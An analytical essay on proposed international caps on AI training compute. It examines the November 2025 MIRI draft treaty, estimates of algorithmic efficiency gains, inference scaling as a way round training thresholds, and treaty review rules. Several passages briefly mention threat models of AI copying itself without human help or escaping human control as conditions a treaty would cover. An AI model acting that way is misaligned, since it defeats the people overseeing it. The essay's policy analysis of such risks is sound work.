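As of December 2026, no international cap on training compute exists. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the efforts to agree on one as "still in very early stages".

Governments have so far adopted compute thresholds rather than caps. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a similar way. A misplaced threshold makes some developers do needless paperwork or lets them escape scrutiny, whereas a misplaced cap would stop harmless work or permit the models it was supposed to prevent. If the capability achievable with a given amount of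 compute keeps changing, that is therefore a bigger problem for a cap than for a threshold.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by the technical body running it.

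| Compute for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

Companies could keep running the models they already had, though a separate, lower limit would apply to training those models further.

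Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous either, so they set their proposed ban slightly below what developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the ban, as would training between 50 and 100 other models that already existed. Scher and colleagues wanted this margin partly as a buffer against better training methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

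The lower figure has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. Models trained with that much compute had also seemed harmless. Inspectors could track how methods improve by testing models trained with amounts of compute between the two figures.

The draft counts every stage that changes the model's internal settings, including reinforcement learning, as part of a training run, so a developer couldn't escape the cap by moving compute out of pretraining. Developers would have to count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so switching to less precise 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did to save time, would not lower the count.

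Article VIII goes further than a cap. It restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper in compute;
- ways of training outside monitored sites or of evading the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

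Arms treaties have usually not restricted research, which is why Brito and Intriligator expected them to speed up innovation. Scher and colleagues proposed restricting research too, because AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, and developers limited in one could still advance through the other. In 1969, Gerard Smith made the same argument against a narrow limit on missiles.

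### How better methods erode a cap

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures a gain in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways such gains weaken a cap. First, a model that once needed more compute than the cap allows no longer does. Later, it needs so little that a developer could train it on a small group of chips that nobody monitors. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

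The time this takes depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose a capability needs F FLOP today, the cap is L, and the compute required falls by a factor of g every year. The capability fits under the cap after t years, where:

t = ln(F/L) / ln(g)

For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the draft's two thresholds would last this long:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
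|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In the last column, a developer could train the model without asking anyone.

### Estimates of the rate

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early measurement of efficiency gains in image recognition, found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year on average.

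Language models have improved faster, by about three times a year according to a 2024 estimate that both the MIRI draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rely on. The latter adds that chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these gains make a given capability nearly four times cheaper every year, so the number of organisations that can afford it grows even faster than would be expected from the FLOP figures alone.

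Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of about six times a year. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same methods on models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

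e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The estimates from the three Llama families are 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

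Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which looks at how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier one reached. A critic replied that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic expected that excluding those models would give roughly the same rate as earlier work.

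Both rates matter for a cap. If the first model with a dangerous ability came from a wasteful training run, rivals could quickly cut the compute needed by training more efficiently. After that they would need new discoveries, and the slower rate is a better guide. A sixtyfold improvement every year for several years seems very unlikely. But a single large improvement could still weaken a cap considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

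### Models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The example's 10²⁶ figure is realistic. In a December 2026 statement published alongside Kaplan's comparison of its models with OpenAI's, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train each of most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the news, that this compute figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

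Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss powerful models. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

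The news poses a problem for a compute cap, but it doesn't show that a small project could now train the most powerful models. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs that much compute would take 3.2 years to fit under 10²⁴ FLOP, only about seven months longer than one that needs 10²⁶. Outsiders can only guess at such figures, because companies usually keep them secret from competitors.

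### What a cap would add

Algorithmic efficiency has risen quickly for more than a decade without any cap on training compute, much as multiple-warhead missiles were spreading before SALT I. Only an increase in that pace could therefore be attributed to a cap.

A cap would keep companies from competing by training on more compute, so their managers would probably move some people from building huge training runs to finding better methods. But in Ho and colleagues' formula, a better method adds as much capability to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as to one of 10²⁴. If that is right, a cap would not make any given discovery more useful, and developers already have strong reason to look for better methods. American chip controls explain only a small part of DeepSeek's savings, which also suggests that a cap would have a modest effect.

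Nor would a cap free much money for research. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore account for at most about 2.5 per cent of the company's R&D compute spending for those six months, and five would account for at most about an eighth. The real price of a chip-hour may be higher, and the company's largest models may use several times more compute, but much of the remaining R&D spending must go to experiments, abandoned runs and similar work.

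A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.1 million on the same assumptions. Anthropic's R&D budget for six months could pay for around 4,000 experiments of this size, and a cap on the size of each run would allow all of them. The MIRI draft's requirement to seek approval and use only approved methods would restrain these experiments far more than its ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cap would also influence which methods researchers look for. Some methods may only show their value in very large runs, so nobody could legally discover or test them. Methods that work best in small runs would do the most to undermine the cap.

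Even so, a cap could slow AI a great deal. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 of that coming from better methods. If compute stayed fixed and methods kept improving at the same pace, progress would continue at a little over half its former speed. A cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would also lower new models' scores by 0.77 units at the start. Developers would need about 2.6 years of better methods to make up that loss, and until then their new models would be no better than the old ones. Without the cap, the best models would have gained 1.4 units over the same period, two and a half times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

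In the earlier example, the cap on big ships permanently weakened the navy, whereas a fixed compute cap mainly delays advances in AI. Finke accepts this, writing that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amount of compute developers commonly use.

### Compute as an input to research

These calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate. They might not, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Compute has grown as methods have improved, which makes it hard to tell how much one depends on the other. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If much of the recent improvement in methods came from bigger budgets for experiments, a limit on those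 budgets would slow further improvement.

AI systems now do part of the research, which could reduce the need for people but not for compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's code was more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents had at least doubled what each researcher achieves. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

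METR also studied Anthropic from the inside, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR credited AI with 80 per cent of the speed-up in the company's research, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about a critique of the assessment.

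The critique argues that compute deserves a good part of that credit. It uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company also buys more compute for experiments. On this view, AI's share of the speed-up falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent, and the extra compute accounts for 36 per cent. One Anthropic researcher is quoted as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The critique assumes that the company can keep adding compute at the same price, which its author thinks is probably wrong. METR did not expect a shortage of compute for experiments to hold the company back much over the next twelve months.

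The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the speed of research matters for a cap. The table starts from a sixfold yearly gain and assumes that this gain speeds up or slows down in proportion to the speed of research.

| Change in research | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Twice the compute | 12 times | 1.9 |
| A tenth of the compute | 1.9 times | 7.2 |
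| Twice the labour, same compute | 14 times | 1.8 |
| Twice the labour, a tenth of the compute | 2.5 times | 4.9 |

So a shortage of research compute could more than cancel out a doubling of labour, but only if the shortage was severe. A cap on single runs would not create such a shortage. An agreement would have to limit the total compute that companies use for experiments, or what they may do with it. The formula may understate the effect of such a limit, because additional labour helps less than these figures imply if ideas are of little use without experiments to test them.

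Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. With these figures from several companies, a government could at least see whether methods improve more slowly where researchers have less compute.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Michaela Dodge is the author of the book on arms control myths mentioned earlier, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is not a class of weapons that suits the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control, but a general-purpose technology that makes countries more powerful in many ways. The same model can draft a legal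 brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". What countries really compete over is chips, models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these can be inspected or limited. (A footnote says that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of the authors.)

This objection is strong against a treaty on how people use AI but weaker against a compute cap, which would apply before a model exists and which inspectors could check by tracking chips.

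Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also relies on keeping track of chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access through the cloud. A government can't deny chips to anyone if it can't track them, and the article describes how badly the current controls leak. Improving algorithms would also weaken this policy, because every chip that reached China could do more each year.

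Their political argument is harder to answer. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and China to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. They also think China wants limits because it is behind. The MIRI draft addresses cheating by placing inspectors from both countries at each monitored site, which would catch more violations than a treaty based on trust. But each government would have to let its main rival's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing to that.

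### Lower caps and capability tests

Lowering the cap regularly could offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. To hold capability steady if efficiency rose sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. In the third year it would drop below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold. Inspectors would then have to watch far more projects, including much smaller ones, and work that had been legal and harmless when the agreement began would need permission or be banned.

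Each reduction also requires agreement. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States or China could restore the old figure by refusing its consent. A country that was ahead in efficient methods would have a good reason to refuse, because the old cap would suit it better than its rival. A schedule of automatic reductions that could be stopped only if both governments consented would avoid this problem. But it would sometimes cut too fast, because the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year.

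Governments could instead limit what models can do. Finke's examples are models that can copy themselves without human help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. McCandlish likewise wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a training run. Such a limit wouldn't weaken as methods improved, because it would apply to what a model can do.

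Finke argues that nobody has yet defined levels of capability that would hold up against developers trying to evade them, and that governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Another problem is that a test can only be run on a model that already exists. Barnett points out that a developer that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

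Testing a model's abilities is a useful addition to a compute cap but a poor substitute for one. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. They could also use the results to judge when the cap had become too high. Without tests, they could only estimate this from general trends.

### Restrictions on research

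Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Even an imperfect ban could help. If it halved the speed of progress, a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would fall to about 2.4-fold, and a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5.1 years instead of 2.6 to become achievable with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Enforcement would start with the few people who can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. It would be hard for a secret programme to recruit many of them without anyone noticing.

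Limits on algorithm research would be hard to enforce. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them with an unusual idea might be enough to make training more efficient. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments would be reluctant to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors, and a country without such a programme would struggle to prove it. These limits would be much harder to check than a ban on missile flight tests would have been, because research on algorithms produces nothing as visible as a flight test until somebody trains a large model with the results.

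Automation makes restrictions on AI research harder to enforce. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement, they did not think existing AI was clearly capable of substantially speeding up the development of superintelligence. That assumption looks much weaker in late 2026. If an agreement let companies keep running their current models, those models could do part of the prohibited research, and interviews with human researchers would reveal less and less of it.

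The restrictions would also have serious drawbacks. The ban on more efficient chips would give up electricity savings unrelated to superintelligence, and limits on teaching and publishing would raise questions about free speech. The draft's closest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it here only because they think the alternative could be extinction.

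According to backslashN, another proposal, called Plan A, would instead make advances in algorithms public, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. Publishing the advances would stop one country from gaining a secret lead and show inspectors how much the cap had weakened. But it would give each advance to anyone with unmonitored chips. If the most capable models need less compute than the plan assumed, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, this policy would become dangerous sooner.

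### Finke's review conditions

A cap also needs a rule for when it should end or change. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, including the Washington treaty and START, and found that none defined what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre, so members would have a chance to respond if a country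 outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up.

Leaving the conditions until later is sensible because experts do not yet agree on what would make advanced AI safe. But Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as it did. Four months' notice is also very short compared with the two years that the Washington treaty required. Finke would drop the right to leave if no country outside the agreement could build advanced AI, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. That is an odd lesson to draw from a treaty that Japan ended by giving notice.

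The larger difficulty is that Finke's conditions are about when to raise the cap. Over five years, efficiency would improve 243-fold if it tripled each year, and nearly 7,800-fold if it grew sixfold each year. By the first review, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that would need between 2.4 × 10²⁶ and 7.8 × 10²⁷ today. Without limits on research, the cap would probably stop holding back today's most advanced capabilities before the members agreed on how to relax it. They would need a way to tighten the cap well before then, with reviews every few months and a measure of efficiency that both the United States and China accepted.

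## Inference scaling under a training cap

A cap on training compute would limit the compute used to make a model, but not the compute used to run it. Developers could still improve a finished model's performance by using more compute each time someone uses it, a method called inference scaling. OpenAI drew attention to the method in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) warned that inference scaling could stop rules based on training compute from working, because a model below the threshold might perform like one above it.

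### Ways to spend more compute on a task

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it writes, so longer answers take more computing. It can use the extra tokens to work through a problem in steps and go back to correct mistakes. If it can also run programs, it can test its own code and use any error messages to revise it.

A developer can also have the model make many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

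1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40 per cent in ten attempts and 92 per cent in fifty. But someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that can be tested and much harder for medical advice. More attempts also don't help with problems the model can't solve at all. If the chance per attempt is 5 per cent on half the problems in a test and zero on the rest, the score can never go above 50 per cent.

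Developers also combine several agents, which are models that act step by step and use tools. One agent might plan a job while others do the parts and another checks the results. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability depends as much on the surrounding software, including its tools and memory, as on the model. A training cap would not limit that software.

### What the extra compute buys

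*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One test used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. The models could use up to 5 million tokens on each question and submit answers repeatedly. On average, their first answer was right about 24 per cent of the time. Repeated answers raised their score to about 33 per cent, or to about 50 per cent if the testers told them whether each answer was right.

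The higher figure is less relevant to ordinary use, where nobody has the answer key. Even the lower figure comes from lenient scoring, which counts any correct answer a model submitted, including one it later abandoned.

The next table shows how much the same models gained when they got more tokens than testers usually allow. The gains are averages in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own points scale.

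| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

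The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The two software tests started from high token limits, so they show little about how much the first few million tokens helped. Gains flattened most clearly on HealthBench, where using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found larger effects in cybersecurity. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. Each further gain gets more expensive, because in AISI's earlier tests each doubling of the tokens added about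 the same number of points to the success rate.

Newer models gained more from extra inference compute than older ones. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier than their successors. If the ability to use extra inference compute depends partly on large training runs, a training cap would also make inference scaling less useful for new models. But the ability might come mainly from better training methods, and the tests don't separate the effect of those methods from the effect of larger training runs.

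### Replacing training with inference

Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate more cautiously that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training, after which performance usually stops rising. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

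Suppose a company wants the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap limits it to 10²⁴. By Ord's rule, it would need about 720 times the usual inference to make up the difference. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combine the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token for training with one of two for running the model. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model would have about 910 billion parameters and the smaller one about 91 billion. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, the compute needed is:

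| | Trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, normal inference | Trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 720 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training plus a million answers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Training plus a billion answers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Training plus 100 billion answers | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The smaller model needs less total compute until it has given about 760 million answers. A service that answered a billion questions a day would pass that point on its first day, because each answer takes 72 times as much compute as one from the larger model. At $2 per chip-hour and half the chip's top speed, an answer would cost about 15 cents from the smaller model and a fifth of a cent from the larger one. The cap would therefore be a heavy burden on cheap products for the general public, but would have little effect on a laboratory or a military that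 wanted a few thousand very good answers.

This example assumes the small model can make good use of 720 times the inference, which is near the top of the range Pistillo and Villalobos give for general tasks. The assumption would probably fail on a benchmark like HealthBench.

A developer could also reduce the compute needed for heavy inference by training a smaller model on more data. Roberts and colleagues found that developers should do this when they plan to sample a model many times. Halving the parameters and doubling the data leaves training compute, and therefore compliance with a cap, unchanged, but halves the compute needed to generate each token. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on simple tasks.

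### Training that looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is ordinary inference, so it isn't obvious how much of the computation should count toward a training cap.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the same approximations to reinforcement learning. By these approximations, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer trains once on every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the FLOP. The share rises to about three quarters if the developer trains on only one attempt in ten.

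Inference's share can look larger still when measured by chip use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for an open model, puts chip use for inference at about 5 times that for training in one setup and 14 times in another. A rule that excluded inference would miss most of the chips in such a run.

Developers often divide the work between separate groups of chips, as in *INTELLECT-3* (2025). *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that generating attempts depends mainly on fast memory, while updating the parameters needs fast arithmetic. An inspector who saw only the chips generating attempts would see a model answering questions. One clue would be that those chips receive new versions of the model much more often than chips running an ordinary service.

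A model's outputs can also become training data for its successor. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, which used a lot of inference to look many turns ahead before choosing a move. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, DeepMind trained it to predict the moves this search had found, then repeated the process with the improved program. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 with the search. Without the search, its rating was 3,055, roughly the level of a professional player, because training had permanently given it part of the skill that the search provided.

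Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good play from bad. Ord was unsure whether the same cycle of training new models on the output of existing ones would take language models very far. But even a few rounds could weaken a cap if companies are allowed to generate unlimited training data this way. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building on an earlier model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten.

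### How the draft agreement and current laws count it

The draft agreement of November 2025 limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its cap for new models. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications.

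The limit looks strict enough to matter. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Both figures are rounded, but turning V3 into R1 probably took several times more than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft counts reinforcement learning as training. That arguably includes the attempts a model makes during the process, though a treaty would need to make that explicit. The draft deals with model-written data separately, by letting inspectors see all the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and by including ways of generating data among the methods that need approval.

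Inspectors would also check that chips running existing models weren't training new ones. One idea in the draft is to connect these chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster links than inference. In reinforcement learning, this would hinder the chips that update the model but not necessarily those that generate the attempts it learns from.

The EU's AI Act already treats some inference as training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), developers must count the compute they use to generate training data and to fine-tune a model. In the technical report *Thomson* (2026), one developer applied the guidelines by counting 32 chips that only scored the model's answers in each stage of reinforcement learning.

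*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the guidelines, if a small model is distilled from a larger one, the larger model's compute also counts toward whether the rules for general-purpose AI apply. None of this covers the compute that customers use after a model's release. Ansari found no duties based on such use in the EU's law, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) or the UK's voluntary code.

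Regulators and researchers also disagree about how much extra training should count as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested 15 per cent for the American reporting rule, citing evidence that fine-tuning begins to improve general performance at about that level. For a model the size of V3, the draft agreement's limit is about 3 per cent. The EU uses its figure to decide who has to do paperwork, so it can be much looser than a limit meant to stop models from improving.

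### The comparison with multiple warheads

Inference scaling would weaken a training cap in roughly the way multiple warheads weakened the SALT I launcher freeze, because each model could do more while its training compute stayed within the limit. As with warheads, the change would be hard to see from outside, since a data centre's power use doesn't show whether its chips are answering many easy questions or a few hard ones.

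But a government pays most of a warhead's cost up front, while a company pays for inference every time its model answers. A missile with ten warheads can also attack ten targets, whereas using ten times as many tokens may raise a test score by only a few points.

Large-scale inference is also harder to hide than a warhead. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under a training cap. In the example above, 16 H100 chips, the most the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, could produce at most about 5,000 of the longer answers a day. That is far too few for a large business but could be enough for a small group working on a weapon.

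The biggest difference is economic, because AI companies sell inference and a limit on it would affect everyone who uses AI for work. Extra warheads had no civilian use, so banning them would not have deprived the public of anything. It is also too late to stop inference scaling before it spreads, because it is already part of everyday products. In 1969, a ban on flight tests might still have kept multiple warheads out of service.

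### Proposals for regulating inference

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the total. If a developer ran a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at 1,000 times the normal level, regulators would treat it as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But the same model's total would vary with the task and with how long each customer let it run. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which might matter in mathematics and coding.

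Ord objects that thresholds are supposed to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and that this change would make the thresholds depend on how people use a model. He suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models with extra training that helps them benefit from heavy inference. This seems more practical, because a developer knows before release whether it has trained a model to reason at length. By late 2026, however, so many models are trained this way that the lower threshold might become the normal one.

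Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and also regulate inference. He assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen. But he rated none adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the models itself. The methods may therefore help a country regulate its own companies, but they would be a poor basis for a treaty between the United States and China. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking training runs does.

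Researchers in Ansari's survey disagree about whether to keep thresholds. Sara Hooker considers them shortsighted, partly because they ignore inference, while Alexander Erben and colleagues defend them and propose better ways to measure and update them. Ord wrote that the threshold in the EU's law brings oversight only once a company deploys a model, which would let a company use heavy inference privately to train better models. But Ansari cites Pistillo, who later concluded that the law also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

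Barnett thinks governments should concentrate on preventing dangerous models from being trained. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so controlling its use would mean monitoring even small clusters. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it depends on knowing which models are dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at a range of inference budgets, since a model that looks safe after a million tokens may succeed at a dangerous task after fifty million.

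### How much a cap would add

Inference scaling spread without any cap on training. By the time Ord wrote in 2025, OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Companies adopted the method because it produced better answers. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a loophole that developers could use to avoid a threshold, but they give no example of a developer doing so.

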